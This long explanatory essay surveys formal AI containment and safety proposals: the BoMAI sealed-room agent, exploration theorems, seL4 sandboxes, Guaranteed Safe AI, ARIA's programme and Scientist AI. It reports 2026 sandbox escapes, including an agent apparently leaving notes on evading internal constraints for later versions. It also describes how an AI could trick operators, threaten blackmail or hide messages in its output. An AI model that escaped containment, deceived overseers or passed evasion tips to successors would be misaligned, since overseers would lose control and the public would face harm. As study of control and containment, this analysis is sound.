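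Two models can fit everything BoMAI has seen so far, one in which the reward is the number the operator enters and another in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers differ only if something alters the memory, which has never happened. But under the memory model, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number. Ordinary experience can't separate the two models, so BoMAI's choice between them depends on their starting probabilities.

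Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise memory use. A world-model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only *ℓ* cells during one, and its starting probability is proportional to β*ˡ*, where β lies between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens can compute outside events between episodes, when memory is unlimited. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to compute them during the episode, which should take extra cells. If β is 0.1 and the second model needs three more cells, it starts with a thousandth of the first model's probability, other things being equal. The ratio stays the same as long as both make the same predictions.

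They call a model benign if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Their safety theorem is:

P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

If developers make β small enough, there is a 99% chance that BoMAI will reach an episode after which it has no incentive to affect the outside world, however long it runs. The theorem doesn't specify how small β must be or when that episode will come.

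The penalty in the original design counted only memory cells, although a program can also store information in its internal states. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) counts both, since doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell.

### The least secure assumptions

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| BoMAI's set of models includes the true world and the mentor's true policy | The set can include everything computable, but then no real computer could do the calculation |
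| Every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one | Intuition and a small survey of trained agents |
| No information leaves the room during an episode | An outline design for the room |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | A verified operating system with no outside connection |

The memory assumption seems the least secure to me. Among ten trained agents, Cohen and colleagues found that those for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks, with between 8 and 1,600 units in the widest layer. They offer this only as preliminary evidence, and it is weak evidence on whether a dangerous model of a particular room takes more memory than a benign model of the same room. If even one accurate, dangerous model took less memory, the penalty would favour it, and a smaller β would favour it more.

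The guarantee also applies only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already learned a great deal about the outside world before anyone puts it in a room.

The proposed room is expensive but conceivable. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum, two concrete walls and a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum layer during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. They do not fully solve the engineering problem of stopping vibrations from carrying information through the solid support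 that holds up the glass box.

Even if every assumption holds, the operator still leaves with whatever BoMAI printed. BoMAI earns reward for solutions that convince the operator, so it might supply a patch with a flaw that the operator misses. Cohen and colleagues think people could find and correct such errors over later episodes. They worry more about blackmail, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They answer that the operator can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator.

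BoMAI can keep learning forever, but its starting probabilities and its rule for choosing actions never change. If an update made it count the next episode's reward too, something the operator did between the two episodes could raise its total, so BoMAI could again benefit from influencing the outside world. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a system that can edit how it learns or what it maximises.

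### Why a perfect explorer destroys itself

BoMAI leaves exploration to its mentor, but most reinforcement learners have to explore for themselves. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what can happen when such a learner has too strong a performance guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is lenient in one way, because an agent that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as possible in the pit.

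The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward for ever, which the paper calls the "No Heaven" assumption. Then for any event, with probability 1, the agent either makes it happen or loses access to it, meaning that the agent stops getting recurring, recognisable chances to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The paper uses the word "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself.

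Suppose an agent presses a button three times and never again. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after a fourth press. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment therefore can't stop at three presses or at any other number. If each press carries the same small risk of destroying the agent, its destruction eventually becomes almost certain. A similar result holds for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

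The theorem covers any event, including a breach of containment. If the coding agent were asymptotically optimal and kept getting chances to write outside its repository, it would eventually do so. The developers can prevent this only by making the event inaccessible, which is the purpose of a sandbox, but a sandbox that fails once in a million attempts would only delay the breach.

The theorem applies over unlimited time and doesn't specify when the disaster will come. No trained language model is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that today's agents will destroy themselves. An agent can also avoid the problem by accepting that it may miss something good. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing now but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. If an attempt at the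 second action fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Trying again is worth at most about 0.46, so an agent that maximises expected reward should stop.

A self-improving system explores whenever it tries an update with unknown effects. The theorem means its developers can't guarantee both that it will eventually find the best way to act in every possible world and that it will never make a fatal mistake.

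### What safer exploration gives up

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which asks a mentor to choose an action when Mentee expects to learn enough from the answer. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never asks. It might do better than the mentor, but the theorem no longer guarantees the best achievable reward.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but it may still walk into a trap when it acts on mistaken beliefs.

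A mentor who chooses actions may be safer than one who approves the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions simply because these are complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise them as dangerous. A person who reviews a self-improving agent's updates is approving proposals, and so has to recognise the danger.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes making the agent itself cautious. The agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose it has four models with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. It uses the first three, which total 98%. If a new action is worth 0.9 in the first two but 0.1 in the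 third, and the usual action is worth 0.5 in all three, the agent takes the usual action. But if only the 2% model predicts a disaster, the agent ignores that prediction unless its designers raise the threshold enough to include that model.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic enough agent will, with a probability as high as the designers like, never be the first to cause a given event. The event must belong to a class that the designers' choice of models covers, but they don't have to describe it, so the result can protect against failures that nobody thought of. The agent can still cause the event once the mentor has done so. The theorem also applies to useful new events as well as harmful ones, so this caution works against the novelty that an open-ended system needs. Like BoMAI, the general version of the agent requires far too much computation to run.

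How often an agent must ask a mentor for help depends on whether it can learn how the mentor acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must ask constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable by the usual standard, the rate of asking can fall to zero without giving up safety in the long run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose actions permanently change their situation. The number of questions can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps. If it were the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the agent would ask 1,000 questions in a million steps.

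This second result depends on the agent applying what it learned in one situation to similar ones. That is harder to rely on when the agent keeps moving to new kinds of work, where its mentor may not know what is safe either.

### What a verified sandbox proves

The sealed room needs a computer that enforces its limits, and the best-known proofs about such enforcement are for seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its C code implements an abstract specification of the kernel's behavior. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes later proofs that reach the binary code the processor runs. The proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

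A developer could use seL4 to give the coding agent access to its repository and nothing else. The proof would not depend on the agent's properties, so it would hold for every successor after any number of updates. This is close to the lasting containment guarantee that a self-improving system needs, as long as the agent can't change the kernel or its own permissions. When the developers change the kernel, they have to update the proofs.

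seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually clear list of assumptions. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every relevant channel. The developers know that it doesn't, because it leaves out information that a program could reveal through its timing.

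The third assumption would matter if the coding agent could write drivers for such devices, because a faulty driver could let a device overwrite the kernel. The developers also admit that one part of the argument about memory could contain human error. They reasonably regard the list as an achievement, because someone who wants to trust the system can check a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code.

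The proof also doesn't ensure that people configure the system correctly. If an administrator gives the agent network access by mistake, even a perfect kernel will allow it. The seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover. A sandbox also usually includes programs that run on top of the kernel, such as a service that supplies software packages, and the kernel's proof doesn't show that these are correct.

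### The assumptions that failed in 2026

Headlines about escaped AI in 2026 grouped several kinds of failure together. In a personal blog post, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorts them by cause. He places the weak point in infrastructure in three cases: OpenAI's July incident, Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, and a "host-trust handoff" involving the coding tool Cursor. The fourth case was a controlled honeypot study by Anthropic.

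In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* reports that OpenAI had left off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing risky cyber activity, to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that the models had limited network access so that they could install software through a third-party program, which had a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the program's maker knew about.

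The developers had assumed that the permitted channel could carry only what they intended. A verified kernel would not have helped much, because it would have correctly allowed the models to use the program and the program to use the network.

The incident also shows why BoMAI needs both of its protections. Gold describes the models as trying to do as well as possible on the test. The test was still running when they got out, so anything useful they found outside might have raised their score. Limiting how far ahead an agent counts reward therefore gives little protection if the agent can reach the outside world before the episode ends.

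Anthropic's case was simpler. A "miscommunication" accidentally gave models internet access in three instances, according to ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*. Containment depended on people setting up the environment as planned, and no proof about the software would have prevented their mistake.

ITPro also quotes a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that an OpenAI agent left notes on how agents could get free of the company's internal constraints, apparently for later versions of itself. ITPro suggests that the agent may only have been updating a file it was allowed to edit. Either way, a later agent that read the notes would learn the same thing. If the report is accurate, the developers were wrong to assume that one run could pass nothing dangerous to the next. Preventing this is especially hard to guarantee in a self-improving system,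 because such a system depends on carrying lessons from one version to another.

Training could have the same effect without any notes. If leaving the sandbox helps an agent score well in a training run, the training can make its successors more likely to leave too.

Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the July test should have run on machines with no internet connection. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, made a similar suggestion to Gold, even if it meant that engineers had to fly to a data centre and plug in there. She also wants companies to be able to cut a model's network access by hand. For a coding agent, developers could copy the necessary software onto the machines beforehand. Disconnecting the machines would have removed the network channel in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic tests, provided that someone checked the disconnection. People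 would still take the agent's patches out of the room, intending to run them.

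## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British Safeguarded AI programme

Sealing an agent in a room controls how its work gets out, but the work can still do harm once people use it. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a family of proposals for checking that work against a mathematical model of its effects before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

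- The world model describes how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the certificate may concern only its outputs.

### Keeping a power grid within limits

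Britain's power grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz), which drifts when supply and demand don't match. Suppose a controller has to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz by charging and discharging batteries. Let *x* be the deviation from 50 Hz, *u* the controller's correction in one second, and *d* the disturbance from everything else.

1. In the world model, the next deviation is *x* + *u* + *d*, where *d* can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The model gives *d* no probabilities, so the proof must work for every value in that range.
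2. The specification is that *x* always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. The controller cancels half the deviation each second, so *u* = −0.5*x*.
4. The verifier calculates that if *x* is within 0.5 now, the next deviation is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.

A grid that starts within its limits therefore never leaves them, and this calculation is the certificate. A realistic model would have thousands of variables, and if the controller were a large neural network, the limits of neural network verification would also constrain the verifier.

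The certificate also assumes that *d* stays within its limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each second that a power station fails and pushes *d* past 0.1. The guaranteed probability is then 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and almost zero for a year.

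Dalrymple and colleagues rate each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low on the scale | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
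| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale strong enough. If engineers have audited its model, the grid example scores 3 for the model, 3 for the specification and, because people can read the whole proof, 10 for the verifier. When a system is too complicated to model by hand, language models could write the model as a program, or a neural network could learn many possible theories from data, as in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal.

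### The same steps for "do not harm people"

Now suppose the grid is short of power and the controller must choose which districts to cut off. The specification is that this choice must not harm people.

The world model has to include everyone who depends on electricity, such as a patient on a ventilator at home or drivers at a junction whose traffic lights go out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But if the set includes everything a driver might do, no plan will pass, because a driver could speed through the dark junction. With a smaller set, the proof doesn't cover drivers who behave in ways the set leaves out.

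The specification has to define harm, which has unclear boundaries and may depend on what would have happened otherwise. A proxy such as the number of customers without power can fail, because a controller that minimised it would cut off one hospital rather than two houses. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a powerful system optimises against it. They also consider requiring a system never to do what it believes is harmful but, as with honesty, nobody can yet identify those beliefs reliably.

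The verifier's task is the same as before, only larger. It could produce a flawless proof that cutting off the hospital meets the specification.

### Proofs from systems that nobody trusts

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the framework paper, had made a stronger claim the year before. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their argument relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. However intelligent a system is, it can't produce a valid proof of something false, so people can use its proofs without trusting it:

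1. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
2. A powerful AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call this "proof-carrying code".
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough.
4. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

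Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs of safety throughout society. In a bioterrorism attack, for example, the AI that designs the virus, the machine that makes its DNA and the drones that spread it would each operate only with such a proof. They expect that most programs people deploy this way would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover algorithms for other software to run.

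They say it is the only path because, if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find and exploit the weakness. That is a good reason to be suspicious of unproved systems, but a system can be safe even if no one can prove it, as the theorems about automatic checkers show.

A valid proof also covers only what the specification mentions. If 1,024 battery schedules all meet the specification, an untrusted AI can hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework paper, proposes that the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, so it can only give that answer or decline. Many practical problems have more than one good answer, though, and for those she suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

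### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

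Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. The limit on *d* in the grid example is true as long as the real disturbance stays below 0.1, even though it doesn't predict any particular disturbance. She adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they differ.

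Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape, responded in a comment that such monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection doesn't apply to a guarantee that openly depends on assumptions, because someone has to check whether they still hold. But the monitor has to act in time, and a failure that moved the frequency by 0.6 Hz within a second would break the limit before the backup could respond.

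Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while the body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that such a precise prediction is unnecessary, because it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This means modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair of proteins. She accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that her wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. The test would also miss a possibility Dickson mentions, that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence into a cell. In his talk *Formal Verification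 is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biology is ready for any of this, given that about 40% of RNA is still unknown.

Omohundro gives a different answer in the comments on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the DNA machine would provably make nothing else. This is far more practical, but the proof shows only that the machine follows the list. This guarantee is weaker than the one he proposed with Tegmark, that AI would produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

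Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs complete data on its starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a model that only sets limits doesn't need such data, and the grid example supports her. The controller needs to measure the frequency, but not how much power each kettle in the country is using. Even if the measurement is wrong by up to 0.1 Hz, the next deviation is at most 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.4 Hz, still within the limit.

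Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. For a self-improving system, this question comes up again after every update.

Ammann agrees with Dickson about much of the approach's scope. She thinks it suits problems that scientists understand well, such as managing grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood problems to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. The complaint is fair, because a certified grid controller would be valuable but would not show how to certify an agent that writes arbitrary code and talks to people.

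### Objectives that training misses and specifications leave out

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can neither specify exactly what they want nor train a system that fully achieves what they specify. It divides the training shortfall into three errors. Suppose engineers train a grid controller to keep costs down, and the best possible controller would cost £10 million a year to run.

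- Approximation error: the network is too small to represent that controller, and the best it can represent costs £11 million.
- Estimation error: the training data come from three mild winters, which make a £13 million controller look best.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds even that one, and produces a controller that costs £14 million.

The total of these errors can't be negative, and in practice it is almost never zero. Maier and colleagues state that none of the individual errors can be negative, which isn't quite right, because stopping early sometimes produces a system that does better on new data. They add that a system can change the conditions it was trained for. For instance, if the controller affected electricity prices, people would start using power at different times.

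None of this weakens Guaranteed Safe AI much, because the verifier checks the finished controller and doesn't depend on the training having worked. Specification is a more serious problem. Maier and colleagues argue that as optimisation gets stronger, a system that pursues an imperfect objective may eventually start making things worse as measured by the true objective, and that nobody can predict when. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because otherwise people are likely to lose control of it.

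The claim that trained systems fall short of their objectives has strong support. The further claim about losing control also depends on capable agents tending to protect themselves and resist correction, which other researchers dispute. It is hard to say where the limit should be if nobody can locate the breaking point.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly address over-optimisation by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing to gain by going further. In the grid example, 50.2 Hz is as acceptable as 50.0. However, the grid's operators also want low costs, and a controller that minimises costs within the frequency limits will exploit anything the limits leave out, perhaps by wearing out the batteries.

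### ARIA's plan and the arrival of cheap proofs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, is testing the framework through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts build the world model, search for proofs, and train controllers simple enough to verify.

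The programme had three parts, each meant to refute a common objection. The first would show that people can specify safety in the real world, the second that a provably safe controller can compete with an ordinary one, and the third that organisations would use it. By the end, Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the method in at least one valuable domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. He also hoped to persuade governments and companies that this approach could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years, while providing more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In his simplified model of the AI race, cooperation would then become a rational choice.

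By November 2025, AI had improved faster than the plan assumed. ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think he would probably select nobody, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same skills soon. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the first part of the programme, which became a broader open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

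The figures for theorem proving support his expectation. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of theorems from the Metamath library in 2020, and that a Meta system proved 82.6% two years later. According to Ammann's reply, the success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. Dalrymple points out that proofs are also useful for training, because a program can pass a set of tests by exploiting their gaps, while a proof has to cover every case.

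Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), states that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to examine carefully. Suppose a project spends nine months on proofs and one month on the specification. If the proofs took no time, the project would still take a month, and any mistake in the specification would end up in the finished product. Dickson had predicted that AI would help mainly with proofs, and so far that seems right. But he expected major help with the rest to come only from superintelligence, whereas Ammann wants today's models to suggest specifications and look for counterexamples, with people making the final decisions.

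Some jobs are harder to specify than others. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that translates a program from one language to another. The old program serves as most of the specification, since the new one must do the same thing. But when a coding agent fixes a bug, the program's behaviour is supposed to change, so someone has to define the correct behaviour.

The toolkit is also meant to handle systems too complicated for a hand-written proof. In the grid example, any deviation above 0.2 Hz shrinks at every step, so a deviation of 0.4 Hz becomes at most 0.3 Hz. A quantity that keeps falling until the system is safe is called a Lyapunov function. Nobody could write one by hand for a national grid run by a neural network, but an AI could train a second network to act as one. Checking that function should be much easier than finding it, although the check still requires a proof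 about a network.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA then cancelled its next funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the focus. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat, but it no longer believed that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public. According to Ammann's thesis, international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. Sometime between November 2025 and May 2026, Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

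Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses, which it is now testing with companies. The Safeguarded AI programme runs until the end of 2027. The best evidence for its new direction comes from an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

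Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall does not shape a learner's aims, but it could make containment more reliable. For example, verification could remove flaws like the one that let OpenAI's models escape in July 2026, if the specification ruled out such flaws.

### A fixed check or a new certificate

Suppose the grid controller is now a learner that rewrites itself every night. We can leave the learner unverified and check its actions instead. A gatekeeper outside the learner accepts any correction that brings *x* + *u* within 0.4 of zero, because a disturbance of 0.1 can't then push the deviation past 0.5. If the learner proposes anything else, the gatekeeper uses the original controller's −0.5*x*, which always passes the test. Ammann describes a more general version, the "black-box simplex architecture",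 in which a cautious controller takes over before an advanced one reaches an unrecoverable state.

The grid then stays within its limits no matter how or how often the learner changes, provided the learner cannot alter the gatekeeper or the backup and has no other way to affect the grid. The gatekeeper also limits what an open-ended learner can achieve. If the learner discovers that paying factories to shift their demand works better than using batteries, the gatekeeper has to block those payments until people extend the model to cover them.

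The other option is to certify each successor. Suppose each version cancels a fraction *k* of the deviation. The proof works for any *k* from 0.2 to 1.8. At *k* = 2, the controller would turn a deviation of 0.5 into −0.5, and a disturbance could push it to −0.6, so no valid certificate exists. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each certificate to require fewer resources over time, because many systems can share one specification and the same verification methods. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes again.

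Unlike statistical tests, valid proofs don't use up a risk budget. But if 1,000 certificates depend on the same world model, a single mistake in it can invalidate all of them.

Neither option lets the learner change the rules by itself. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which are rules for changing other rules, enforced by secure hardware. One such contract might require a vote before anyone can change a specification. This would stop a learner from weakening its own gate, but the voters could still approve a bad change.

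The rules may also need to change even if the learner stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will create situations its designers have never seen. Suppose the grid controller works so well that the operators connect many more wind farms, and disturbances grow from 0.1 to 0.2. A correction the gatekeeper accepts could then lead to a deviation of 0.6. Lowering the gatekeeper's threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 would restore the guarantee, but someone would first have to notice that the disturbances had grown.

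## The Scientist AI predictor and its conditional safety argument

A gatekeeper that checks an agent's actions needs a model of what those actions would do, but nobody can write one by hand for most real-world situations. Yoshua Bengio proposes training one. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true without preferring any outcome. Developers could use it to estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

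The predictor could still develop goals of its own and slant its answers to serve them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of this kind if certain assumptions hold.

### Learning from claims without repeating them

An ordinary language model learns to continue human text. People write with purposes, so a model that imitates them may pick up their drives, including self-preservation. Developers then reward the model for answers people approve of. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this trains the model to "care" about the consequences of its outputs and leads to problems such as flattery. Bengio and colleagues call unintended goal-seeking "implicit agency" and warn that a model's answers may not reveal it.

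Scientist AI's training data would record who made each claim, a step called contextualisation. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proved statements enter the data as facts.

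The predictor has to explain these records and evaluate whether each recorded claim is true. If thousands of unrelated sources report that a drug lowers blood pressure, the hypothesis that it does explains all of their reports. In this way the predictor should learn to assign probabilities to facts that nobody observed directly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

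The predictor, *Q*, is trained to match a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior, P₀, which gives every possible causal model of the world some probability and favours those with short descriptions. Updating P₀ on *n* records gives the posterior, Pₙ. The training loss is zero only when *Q* matches Pₙ on every question. Pₙ can be wrong if the data are poor. "Honest" here means only that the effects of an answer play no part in choosing it.

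### Keeping consequences out of training

A published forecast of a bank run can cause one. If developers rewarded the predictor for forecasts that came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what the predictor's answers cause. This excludes both reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes and choosing one version of the predictor over another because it did well in deployment.

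The predictor can still forecast its own influence. During training, it answers questions about what would happen if it gave a certain answer, whether or not it would give that answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also express the ban as a symmetry, which they call consequence invariance. In one example, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast sets the true odds, so any forecast between 25% and 75% is correct. A predictor could steer the counter toward 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the counter was below 5, and its forecasts would always be accurate.

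A predictor that steers towards 5 pushes right at both 3 and −3. Consequence invariance requires its behaviour to stay the same when left and right are swapped, so if it pushes right at 3, it must push left at −3. This rules out steering towards 5, but not towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

Bengio and colleagues prove that Pₙ has this symmetry. A partly trained predictor almost certainly lacks it, so they require it only of the training process. They admit that this is hard to test from outside.

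### Blocking actions that may cause harm

Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. Suppose the estimates are 0.2% and 0.1%. Releasing the answer then doubles the odds of harm, which raises the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by about 0.69. If the threshold for this increase is 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer. This rule assumes that withholding is the safe option, which may not be true for a system that has to act, such as a power-grid controller during a shortage.

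A single estimate can hide disagreement between plausible theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had earlier proposed using the most pessimistic plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step:

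true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

The bound requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, so the true theory must be among those considered.

Suppose four theories have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 20% and 1%. Their weighted average is about 0.9%. If α is 0.03, the first three theories count as plausible, and the bound is the highest of their predictions, 20%. But this bound holds with 95% confidence only if the true theory had a prior probability above 60%. If its prior was one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail then has to include very improbable theories, and some of them may predict disaster from almost any action.

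The 2024 paper tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if the reward is too high. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses the predictor's single estimate, with a cautious threshold to allow for errors.

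### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues make separate arguments for the predictor's accuracy and its safety. The accuracy argument is that *Q* approaches Pₙ with enough computation. They prove that if *Q* converges on the questions people ask, it will almost never be confident where Pₙ is not. For example, *Q* would rarely give a statement more than 99% when Pₙ gives it less than 98%. However, they assume this convergence and don't say how much computation it would take.

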